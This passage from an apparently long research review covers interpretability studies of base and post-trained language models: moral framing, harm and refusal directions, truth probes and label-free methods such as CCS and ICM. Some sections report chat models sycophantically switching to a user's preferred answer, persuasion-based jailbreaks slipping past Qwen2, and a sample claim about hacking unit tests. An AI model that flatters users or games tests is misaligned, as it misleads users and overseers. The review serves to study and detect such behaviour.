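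The last row of the table shows whether the difference between the two tellings points towards "Yes" or "No". The framing direction is the average hidden state after sympathetic versions minus the average after condemning ones. A model scores each possible next word by multiplying its final hidden state by a vector for that word, so the answer direction is the vector for "Yes" minus the vector for "No". In the base model, the cosine between the framing and answer directions stayed below 0.06 at all 34 layers.

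In the post-trained model, the framing caused the change in the answers. When Konrad and colleagues copied the last token's hidden state at layer 20 from the condemning run into the sympathetic one, they recovered 89% of the difference between the answers. Copying in the other direction recovered 52%. Replacing the output of ten attention heads with its average removed 59% of the shift, and replacing ten random heads removed none of it. These tests would provide little information about the base model, because its answers barely differ between the two framings.

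Konrad and colleagues conclude that post-training connected an existing representation of moral framing to the answer. The evidence from post-trained models is solid, since the shift also appeared in nine others, where it ranged from 3.60 to 17.75 logits. The evidence from base models comes from a single model with 4 billion parameters.

### A writer's attitude isn't a verdict

The probe learned to tell sympathetic stories from condemning ones, so what it found in the base model may be a representation of the writer's attitude. Both versions of a story describe the same event, so a model that assessed the event itself should give much the same answer to both. An answer that moved by 12 logits with the story's tone would be a poor assessment of the event. The base model's steady answers are therefore compatible with it making such an assessment and using it to answer.

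To find out, one would have to check across different dilemmas whether the base model leans towards "Yes" for the acts that most readers think are justified. The shift can't measure this because it is the difference between two answers about the same dilemma.

The two versions also differ in whose actions the question is about, not only in tone. "These actions" most naturally refers to Hodor's own actions in the sympathetic story and to his companions' in the condemning one. A model could therefore answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second even if its evaluation of each character's actions were the same in both.

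The post-trained model responded to the acts themselves. In 17 dilemmas its answer moved the wrong way, and in 15 of those the wrongdoer narrated the sympathetic version. In one such story, a man explains why he must kill most of the world's population to save his island. Without these 15 dilemmas, the average shift rose to 15.22 logits and 98% of the shifts were towards "Yes".

The base model's result is also hard to reconcile with the view that base models only predict what characters would say. If the model had continued in the voice of a sympathetic narrator, it would presumably have said that the actions were justified. Either the model didn't attribute the answer to the narrator, or it didn't treat the next word as an answer to the question.

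### Base models may be bad at yes and no

Given a story and a question, a base model might continue with a list of options, a second question or a paragraph of discussion. "Yes" and "No" could then both be unlikely, and the difference between their probabilities could be mostly noise. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by showing base Llama four labelled statements, two true and two false, before the one it had to assess. The model then answered "TRUE" or "FALSE". Konrad and colleagues don't report using such examples or checking that base Gemma could answer simple factual questions about the same stories.

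The researchers also tested other answer words. For nine pairs such as "good" and "bad" or "justified" and "unjustified", the base model's highest cosine averaged 0.04, compared with 0.03 for pairs like "cat" and "dog". The result is therefore less likely to be specific to "Yes" and "No". However, the prompts still asked the same question, and the researchers compared directions without measuring whether those answers changed.

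A low cosine is also weak evidence that a model doesn't use something, since later layers can transform a hidden state before it reaches the output. In the models that Liga and colleagues studied, the heads that mattered for judgments of good and bad contributed a median of 2.2% of the answer directly and had the rest of their effect through later parts of the model. Gemma's unchanged answers are better evidence, but the yes/no format puts that evidence in doubt.

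### When base models do use an evaluation

Base models use the evaluation heads described in the previous section when they complete short phrases, even without being prompted for a judgment. Liga and colleagues gave models a phrase followed only by "is", as in "Comforting a crying child at the playground is". Words of praise and blame received only 2% to 3% of the probability, but the models leaned towards praise for the better version in at least 94% of pairs. Replacing the ten heads' output with its average removed 24% of that preference on moral pairs.

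Post-training doesn't seem to have created this connection. Largely the same heads mattered in each base model and its post-trained version, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. The heads' effects shrank after post-training in the smaller models, by 48% in Llama-3.2-1B, and changed by at most 20% in the three largest. If post-training generally connected moral information to the answer, these effects should have grown.

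The two experiments differ in content and format, and either difference could explain why only one found an effect in base models. Liga and colleagues changed what somebody did, used phrases of a few words and read the verdict from words like "good". Konrad and colleagues changed how a narrator described an event, used stories of 400 to 900 characters and read the verdict from "Yes" and "No".

An experiment that varied the act and the narrator's attitude separately could settle this. Researchers could write four versions of each story, in which a woman either comforts or mocks a child and the narrator is either admiring or hostile. They would give base Gemma each version twice, once ending with "What she did was" and once preceded by several worked examples and followed by a yes/no question. "Yes" should condemn the act in half of the questions, so that a general preference for "yes" isn't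 mistaken for approval. A factual question about each story would check that the model can answer questions at all.

If base Gemma's only problem is with yes/no questions asked without examples, the narrator's attitude should affect both its sentence completions and the yes/no answers it gives after seeing examples. If the model keeps a writer's attitude apart from its verdict, changing the act should change its answers in both formats, and changing the narrator should make little difference. If post-training connects moral information to answers, neither change should affect the base model's answers, although probes could detect both. The results from short phrases make this last outcome unlikely for sentence completions, but it remains quite possible for questions about long stories. Copying hidden states between the four versions would show where the information stops.

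### Harm and refusal in chat models

Harm is easier to separate from behaviour, because chat models refuse some harmless requests and comply with some harmful ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these mistakes to test whether a model's hidden states vary with the harm in a request or with the model's response to it.

One study compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that tell a chat model to reply. At the end of the request, the hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful. Those for a harmful request that the model went on to accept still resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, the hidden states grouped by whether the model accepted or refused, and those for the same request resembled those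 for other accepted requests.

Steering along either the harm direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed a harmless request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

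This is good evidence that the directions are different, but it is less clear what the refusal direction represents. A "No" here answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. When a commenter raised this, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may only produce words typical of refusals, and that it is an open question whether models represent declining to answer as a concept.

The result is also only partly repeatable. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's replies to a question of this kind. Steering reversed 23% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's replies at first, but none in a stricter test that compared the harm direction with a random direction of matched strength.

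The harm representation seems to contain information that doesn't show up in the models' behaviour. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from it and tested it on harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2. The detector caught 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model made to detect harmful requests. They also found that harm directions varied more between kinds of risk than refusal directions did, so a single harm direction may miss some kinds.

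These findings all concern post-trained models, which Zhao and colleagues chose because people use them more than base models. A base model's input normally has no markers that prompt a reply, so the place where refusal appeared comes from the chat format.

### Refusal is mostly new in post-training

Reblitz-Richardson compared refusal in the base and post-trained versions of Olmo 3. In the post-trained version, the refusal direction separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. The same contrast between harmful and harmless requests also gives a direction in the base model. Reblitz-Richardson treats this direction as a possible precursor to the refusal direction.

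The cosine between the base model's direction and the eventual refusal direction was 0.155. Chance would rarely produce a cosine above 0.07, even allowing for hidden states varying more in some directions than in others. The base model therefore has a weak precursor of the refusal direction. Across 13 saved versions from the last stage of pretraining, the base model's direction settled into its final form but came no closer to the refusal direction, with the cosine staying between 0.139 and 0.155.

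Post-training changed the moral subspace much less, leaving a cosine of 0.757 between the base model and the assistant.

The refusal measurement may not be a fair test of the base model, though. Reblitz-Richardson extracted both directions at a marker just before the assistant's reply, and Olmo's developers had removed such markers from the example conversations in midtraining. The base model may therefore not have learned to gather information about harm at that token.

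Du and colleagues' results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. They searched every token position and layer for the most effective direction in each model, but the base and post-trained directions in Llama-3.1-8B still had very low cosine similarity. In a small Qwen model and Gemma-2-9B, they also found that the base model's direction generally had limited effect after post-training.

The post-training recipe may affect how much of the precursor survives. When Du and colleagues added base Llama's direction to harmless requests, Meta's post-trained version refused 8% of them, while a version fine-tuned on the Tülu 3 conversations refused 85%. So the base model's direction can still produce refusals after some kinds of post-training, even where it looks very different from the post-trained model's own refusal direction.

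### What refusal depends on

A new refusal mechanism could still draw on everything the model represents about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in the post-trained Olmo 3 with 42 pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help managing the employer's money honestly. Patching the hidden states from one request into the other shifts the model towards or away from refusal. It also shifts the model along a second direction, which separates approving from disapproving moral judgments. The question is how much of each shift remains when the patch contains only k directions from the model's moral subspace:

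R(k) = shift from patching k moral directions / shift from patching everything

For moral judgment, R rose from 0.05 with one direction to 0.46 with three, 0.59 with eight and 0.66 with sixteen. For refusal, R rose from 0.03 with one direction to 0.27 with three, then was 0.22 with eight and 0.24 with sixteen. Patching a single harm direction gave an R of 0.33 for refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in Olmo 3 depends on a narrow signal of harm, whereas moral judgment uses much more of what the model represents.

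The levelling-off appeared in both sets of pairs that make up the 42, which is reassuring. But the harm direction accounts for only a third of the effect on refusal, so most of what distinguishes a refused request from an accepted one in these pairs is still unidentified. The difference between refusal and judgment is also uncertain. On a related measure it was 0.21, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39. These figures describe movement along directions inside the model rather than actual refusals. In a separate test that varied how bad the user's intentions were, Olmo 3 refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests.

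Results differed in other model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions accounted for 0.85 of the shift in refusal and 0.79 of the shift in judgment, while the harm direction alone accounted for 0.59. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on moral content broadly. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, with the moral directions accounting for 0.54 of the shift in refusal and the harm direction alone for 0.38, but 19 pairs were too few to tell whether its refusals depend on moral content as broadly as its judgments do.

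For GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering, the evidence that answers use the harm representation is only correlational. During the reasoning, the model's refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. Its decision to refuse also wasn't fixed before the reasoning began. The model refused all seven harmless requests that Reblitz-Richardson tried when its reasoning started with an argument that the request was harmful.

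The models differ in size, developer and training, so it isn't clear why Llama is the exception. All four are post-trained, so a narrow connection between harm and refusal in one of them is weak evidence of how much its base model represented about harm.

### Harm probes trained on base models

The first view still needs evidence that a base model's harm direction keeps tracking harm after post-training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026) tested this on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

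The probes were trained on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt left out of its training. On the base models, the probes scored an unsafe prompt above a safe one 88% to 93% of the time (chance is 50%). The best classifier that used only the text reached 73%. Base models therefore represent more about harm than which alarming words a prompt contains.

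Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model, the developer's post-trained version and a model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The scores changed by −1.1 to +2.7 percentage points, and by −1.5 to +5.3 points on a second collection of prompts not used in training.

The probes kept working although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A simple model of the probe's scores shows why this does so little damage. Suppose that the scores for safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres d widths apart. The chance that an unsafe prompt outscores a safe one is then

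A = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ converts a distance into a probability. If the successor's two groups are equally spread in every direction, a rotation by an angle θ reduces d to d cos θ. With d = 2, a rotation of 30 degrees lowers A only from 0.92 to 0.89. The probes lost even less than this in the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation when the angles predicted 82% to 86%.

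The rotation wasn't specific to harm, either. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning generally rotated them about as much as the harm direction. This makes it more plausible that the rotation of Olmo 3's moral subspace wasn't specific to morality.

These results seem to conflict with those of Du and colleagues, who found that base Llama-3.1-8B's direction for harmful requests was very different from the post-trained model's. Tsatsos studied the same two models and found a rotation of only 24 degrees. The two studies probably measured different things. Du and colleagues chose the direction that best controlled refusals, while Tsatsos averaged the hidden states over the last eight tokens of the request, without any chat markers. This fits with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm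 is represented at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the prompt. Together, the three studies make it fairly likely that post-training keeps much of a base model's representation of harm but builds refusal mostly from scratch.

The probe results don't establish that the base model uses its representation of harm, because Tsatsos didn't steer the models or examine their answers. It is also doubtful that the probes detect only harm. The second collection included 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are benign according to its creators' moderation. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of these as unsafe, compared with at most 3% of ordinary requests and 59% to 81% of toxic ones.

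On this collection, the probes also lost much of their advantage over a text-only classifier. For Llama-3.1-8B, the advantage shrank from 18 percentage points to 3. The probes had learned to handle alarming words in the particular patterns that XSTest uses, and did much worse on harmless prompts written by other people.

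## Whether a base model represents truth apart from what it writes

Given the words "Humans use only ten percent of their", a base model will probably write "brain". The claim is false, but people have repeated it so often that a good predictor of text should repeat it too. The model's hidden states could still represent the claim as false, in which case the model writes it only because people do. Or the model may have learned only the popular version, in which case a probe would find the claim represented as true.

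Most research on truth in language models uses statements about facts that few people get wrong, such as "Paris is in France." It therefore provides only indirect evidence about the ten-percent claim. It tests whether models have a general representation of truth and whether that representation ever conflicts with what they write.

### The first truth directions

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states. This worked better than methods that relied on the model's output, according to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported that a linear probe was enough, and that it kept working on new topics and sentence structures. They introduced the difference-of-averages probe that Du and colleagues later used. Li and colleagues (2023) steered models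 along truth directions to make their answers more truthful.

These probes might be detecting differences in wording between true and false statements rather than truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by training classifiers on the wording of Marks and Tegmark's statements alone. On most sets the classifiers did little better than guessing, and the probes generalized to other kinds of statement much better than the classifiers did.

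But a probe can carry over to new statements better than a wording classifier and still do poorly. A wording classifier trained on statements like "Ninety-six is larger than sixty-six" got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because it had learned that true statements start with big numbers. The published accuracies for probes on the same test were 7% and 55%.

### Truth before and after post-training

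Much of the later work uses chat models, so it matters whether their truth directions come from pretraining. Du and colleagues compared base Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with their post-trained versions and found high cosine similarity between each base model's truth direction and that of its post-trained version. They then built probes on each base model and applied them, unchanged, to the post-trained model's hidden states. The table shows how accurate these probes were on new sets of statements, compared with probes built on the post-trained model itself.

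| Test statements | Llama, own probe | Llama, base model's probe | Mistral, own probe | Mistral, base model's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 84.1% | 88.8% |
| Inventors' countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| Classes of animal | 98.8% | 96.5% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 84.2% |
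| Mixed facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

The base model's probe did better than the post-trained model's own probe in seven of the twelve comparisons, and was never more than 2.3 percentage points worse. Steering transferred just as well, with the effects of the base and post-trained directions differing by at most 0.04 in Llama and 0.02 in Mistral on a scale from 0 to 1. The one exception was an intermediate version of Mistral, which Du and colleagues dropped because its probe did no better than guessing.

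Activation patching gave a similar result. The locations that most affected the models' TRUE or FALSE answers were nearly the same before and after post-training, with correlations of at least 0.98 for the finished models. Copying hidden states from the base model into the post-trained one almost always worked, but copying them in the other direction often failed. Post-training seems to keep the base model's representations of facts and add some that the base model can't use. Because the statements might have been too unlike the post-training data to reveal a change, Du and colleagues also tested facts extracted from the Tülu conversations. The locations hardly changed for those either.

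This is good evidence that base models have a truth direction, but much weaker evidence that the direction is separate from what they write. Steering along the direction changes the model's answers, so its output depends on it. The false statements are also ones that hardly anyone would write, such as "Cacti store water in their ears". A direction that tracked only how likely a statement is to appear in text would classify most of these correctly, and would classify the ten-percent claim as true.

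### What the word "not" does to a probe

Negated statements help separate truth from likelihood. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true, although few people would write it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that Azaria and Mitchell's early probes failed on negated versions of the original statements.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained this with two directions. One, g, separates true from false in every statement. The other, p, separates them in ordinary statements but points the opposite way in negated ones. In simplified form, the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones is

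g + p for ordinary statements, and g − p for negated statements

A probe built only from ordinary statements therefore uses g + p. When it scores negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false ones is

(g + p) · (g − p) = |g|² − |p|²

If p is longer than g, this number is negative and the probe tends to classify true statements as false. Building the probe from equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements fixes this, because p cancels out and only g remains.

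Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tracked the two directions through the 32 layers of the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, p accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and g for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%. After that, p's share fell and g's became the larger. The probes performed much as the formula predicts. A probe trained on ordinary statements about cities misclassified almost every negated one in layers 4 to 10, but worked well from the middle layers onward.

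Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions is a stage in the model's processing, not a permanent feature of how it represents truth. On this evidence, the negation failure reflects the researchers' choice of layer more than whether the model represents truth. The failure may also be partly a weakness of smaller models, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation.

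### How far one direction carries

Probes often fail on new kinds of question, which is a harder problem for the idea of a single truth direction. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements that require several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes trained on single facts about cities did badly on these statements. A probe trained on an easier version with only two cities also did badly, scoring 0.57, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82, so the hidden states contained some information about whether the count was right, but not along the same direction.

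A probe trained on one-step sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", scored 0.96 on the factual statements but did much worse on sums with two or three steps. A model that only reads a longer sum may not work out the answer, and then even a perfect truth probe would fail. Poulis and colleagues didn't examine the models' answers, so it's hard to tell whether the models hadn't worked out the sums or the probe missed a representation of truth.

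Poulis and colleagues found that when they put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one they found when the model just read the fact. A base model continuing a self-help book hasn't been asked to check anything, so a probe built from true-or-false questions might miss what the model represents about the ten-percent claim as it writes it. However, they tested only post-trained models, and the question may affect base models less.

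Ying and colleagues found better transfer across subjects. They collected true and false statements about definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In the post-trained Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind of statement worked well on the others. The ethical "truths" were descriptions of good behaviour, such as "I told the jury the correct information", so we would expect this transfer if models have a shared axis for good and true.

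The same probes nearly failed to detect sycophancy in the chat models. The researchers asked each model science and mathematics questions, then repeated each question with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat model, 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one, and 0.74 in the base versions of both.

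Ying and colleagues infer that post-training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood. If so, base models would be the better place to look for a general representation of truth. However, a model that changes its answer because a mathematics PhD disagrees isn't necessarily lying. If its hidden states came to represent the expert's answer as correct, a good truth probe should not flag the new answer.

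*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of getting a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, to sort disputed political claims by truth. The fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated the claims, which were chosen so that truth and political leaning were uncorrelated. Some methods used no labels, an approach the next section covers, and others learned from easy statements such as comparisons of numbers. Most methods sorted the claims by political leaning instead, even when the prompt asked about truth.

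This result favours the view that base models mainly represent writers. Knowing a speaker's party is more useful for predicting how a political speech continues than knowing whether a statistic in it is right. But a model of this size may not have learned whether the statistic is right, so disputed claims are a hard test. The ten-percent claim is a fairer test, because any large model's training data contains many corrections of it.

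### Facts the model never writes

A truth representation that always agreed with the model's answers would be of little use to anyone hoping to correct them. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore measured how much more a model's hidden states reveal about the right answer than its output does. For each question, they took a set of correct and incorrect answers and gave every answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that method of scoring, is

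K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K over many facts than every external score.

One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The post-trained Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", almost none. Using these probabilities as scores gives a K of 3/8. When the researchers showed the model each answer and asked whether it was correct, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group" a 98% chance of being correct. Using these scores instead raised K to 5/8. A linear probe on the hidden states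 ranked both acceptable answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones, for a K of 1.

This example is closer to the ten-percent claim than the Paris examples are. "B58" is strongly associated with BMW, and the model writes that association, but its hidden states still favour the right answer.

Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with three post-trained models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another AI model mark them, and added the right answer if it was missing. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than the best external score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never wrote it in 1,000 tries.

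Some knowledge that looks hidden comes out under a different prompt. Asking the model to check an answer was the best external measure in every comparison, and it largely explains why Llama's gap was so small. Llama often failed to produce answers that it would rate as correct when shown them. A developer could get at that knowledge without a probe by having the model check its own answers.

Only the remaining gap is evidence of facts that a probe can read but the model doesn't express, and that evidence depends on which prompts the researchers tried. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but Gekhman and colleagues compared it with only three. They also trained the probe on labelled examples from about 2,000 questions, and the prompts included none of these examples. A prompt with several worked examples might have brought out more, so 40% probably overestimates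 the knowledge that no prompt could reveal.

Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the right answer.

Laubrock's finding on negated statements is still the clearest case of a gap between what base models represent and what they write. Post-training closed the gap, so the information was hard for the base models to express but not permanently hidden. Neither result involves a falsehood that many people believe.

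### A truthful kind of writer

Even a probe that marked the ten-percent claim as false wouldn't establish that the model represents the claim itself as false. On Joshi and colleagues' (2023) account, a truth direction represents something like "a reliable person wrote this". Encyclopedia editors and textbook authors tend to be right about many things, and people who post hoaxes tend to be wrong about many, so a model can predict the next claim better if it identifies which kind of writer produced the text.

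The mechanism is close to the one Ravfogel and colleagues demonstrated in small networks, and it plausibly explains the puzzle. Reliable writers reject the ten-percent claim, so a base model could represent it as something unreliable people write. The model could still complete the sentence with "brain" because most people who begin it that way believe the claim.

This is a version of the view that base models only represent what writers would say, but it allows a closer match to the truth than Andreas's encyclopedia suggests. In the encyclopedia, no group of writers is more reliable than another. If real text does contain a recognisable group of reliable writers, a direction that tracks what they would say would match the truth except where they are wrong.

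Even under this explanation, the model still has to check facts. "The city of Seattle is in France" has the same style as the true version, so the error is the only sign of an unreliable writer, and the model must compare the statement with what it has learned about Seattle to notice it. The results with sums strengthen this point, because few writers will have written any particular sum, so the model has to work it out. Joshi and colleagues' account may explain why models turn the results of such checks into a general feature.

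Changing the speaker while keeping the claim the same can distinguish a model's belief in the claim from its recognition of a truthful writer. Ying and colleagues told the post-trained Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be a dishonest person, then gave it true and false statements. They labelled the true statements as lies, because a user who has asked for dishonesty expects falsehoods. With those labels, a probe that tracked only literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked only whether the speaker was playing the part would score near 1. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55, so the role had removed most of the separation between true and false along the probes' directions.

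A probe trained on all the sets together, including this one, did well on every set. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence of a general truth direction. But the direction has to mark a true statement as honest in ordinary text and as a lie in the dishonest role, so it can't represent literal truth. It seems to represent something closer to what the situation requires the speaker to say. That may be why steering along a general direction of this kind made Llama-3.1-8B slightly worse at factual questions, while most directions specific to one subject made it slightly better.

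Lampinen and colleagues found that role-play can also reverse a direction in the post-trained Gemma-3-27B. The reversal was similar whether Gemma wrote its side of the conversation or the researchers replayed a script from another model. Steering along the same direction had very different effects at different points in a conversation. But the stable answers to basic science questions suggest that the direction marks more than the speaker's reliability.

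These experiments all use chat models, which post-training has taught to stay in a role. A better test would use a base model and vary the writer's reliability and the claim's truth separately. Researchers could place correct and incorrect one-step sums in both a careful textbook and a rambling hoax, then measure the model's activation along the truth direction at the end of each sum. If the direction represents the writer's reliability, correct sums in the hoax should register as false and incorrect sums in the textbook as true. If it represents whether the sum is correct, changing the writer should make little difference.

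Researchers could run the same test on the claim that we use only ten percent of our brain, placing it once in a neuroscience textbook and once in a sincere self-help book. If the base model represented the claim as false in both, while still predicting "brain" as the next word in the self-help book, that representation would not come from the model's own next word or the writer's opinion. It might still reflect the consensus of other writers, because the model cannot examine a brain.

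## Reading out judgments without human labels

Most of the probes described so far were trained on examples that people labelled, so they can learn people's mistakes. This matters little for simple facts about Paris, but if the labellers believe that humans use only ten percent of their brain, the probe may learn to classify that claim as true. People also can't provide reliable labels for questions they can't answer. Researchers have therefore looked for a model's judgments using only properties that those judgments should have, such as not contradicting each other.

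### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns and colleagues started from the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), writes each question twice, once ending in "Yes" (x⁺), as in "Do humans use only ten percent of their brain? Yes", and once ending in "No" (x⁻). The model reads both versions, and CCS records the hidden state at the end of each. The most obvious difference between the two states is the last word, so CCS removes it by subtracting the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state.

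A linear probe then gives each version a probability p of being true. Burns and colleagues choose the probe's weights to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every statement, so the second term lowers the loss when one of the probabilities is small. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.01.

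Swapping 0.1 and 0.9 leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS sorts the answers into two groups without establishing which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment was more accurate, which requires labels. They also describe how compound statements of the form "A and B" could in principle identify the true group without labels.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. GPT-J is the only one of the five that simply predicts the next token. On GPT-J, CCS was 61.7% accurate, compared with 56.0% for the model's own answers and 78.1% for the probe, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the two.

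### Why consistency doesn't single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't tell truth from any other yes-or-no property. Take an arbitrary property h of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, with h = 1 if it does and h = 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe with

p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

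The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though it outputs "yes" exactly when a question has an even number of letters. A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. Under a slightly corrected version of the loss, reversing a trained probe's outputs on any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged.

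The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A linear probe may be unable to count letters from a model's hidden states, for example. In practice, what CCS finds should depend on which properties stand out in those states. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters.

They first asked the model whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, had instead learned to separate the two words perfectly.

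In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of Alice, an expert everyone copies. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could do this just by checking whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, so they also tried leaving the opinion unstated. The worked examples in this prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. For new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give, while doing well on other topics. Two simpler label-free methods mostly still gave the right topic.

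Someone who thinks that base models represent characters would predict this. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same problem, because adding more consistency conditions wouldn't rule out the beliefs of the many groups and people that a model may represent.

The consistency condition may contribute little to CCS's results. One of the simpler methods omits it and finds the direction along which the differences between the "Yes" and "No" states vary most. Its predictions agreed with those of CCS far more often than the predictions of two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

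### Harmful and safe statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to harm. They wrote pairs such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and added "Yes" and "No" to each. They then checked whether the probe's scores separated the harmful statements from the safe ones, and how often it accepted or rejected both members of a pair:

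contradiction index = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

The index is 0 if the probe fully accepts one statement and rejects the other, and 0.5 if every probability is one half.

The probes reached 75% accuracy in 28% of layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, but in only 1.6% of layers in smaller models. The separation depended partly on meaning, because replacing "not" with the nonsense word "ttt" disrupted it. But the median contradiction index at 75% accuracy was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 of an uninformative probe. Models with instruction or safety training separated the statements better than base models did.

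Even if the probe separated the safe statements from the harmful ones cleanly, it might not have found a representation of harm. The safe statements are also true, or at least widely accepted, and the harmful ones are mostly false, so a direction for truth or for what respectable people agree with would also separate them. Testing for harm would require true statements that are harmful to share, such as working instructions for making a poison, and false statements that are harmless.

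### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

Wen and colleagues designed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) partly to answer Farquhar and colleagues' criticism. CCS compares two answers to the same question, while ICM also compares answers to different questions. It gives a base model a list of claims, each followed by "I think this Claim is", and searches for the set of "True" and "False" labels in which the model can best predict each label from the others.

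For a set of examples x₁ to x_N with labels y₁ to y_N, the mutual predictability is

P = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other examples and their labels)

The method calculates each term by hiding one label, showing the model all the other labelled examples, and recording the probability the model gives to the hidden label. The sum is high when the labels seem to follow a rule the model can infer.

Labelling everything "True" also follows a rule, so people supply logical constraints. Two different answers to a sum can't both be right, for example, and if A is better than B then B isn't better than A. With I as the number of violations, the full score is

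U = αP − I

where α sets the balance and usually starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

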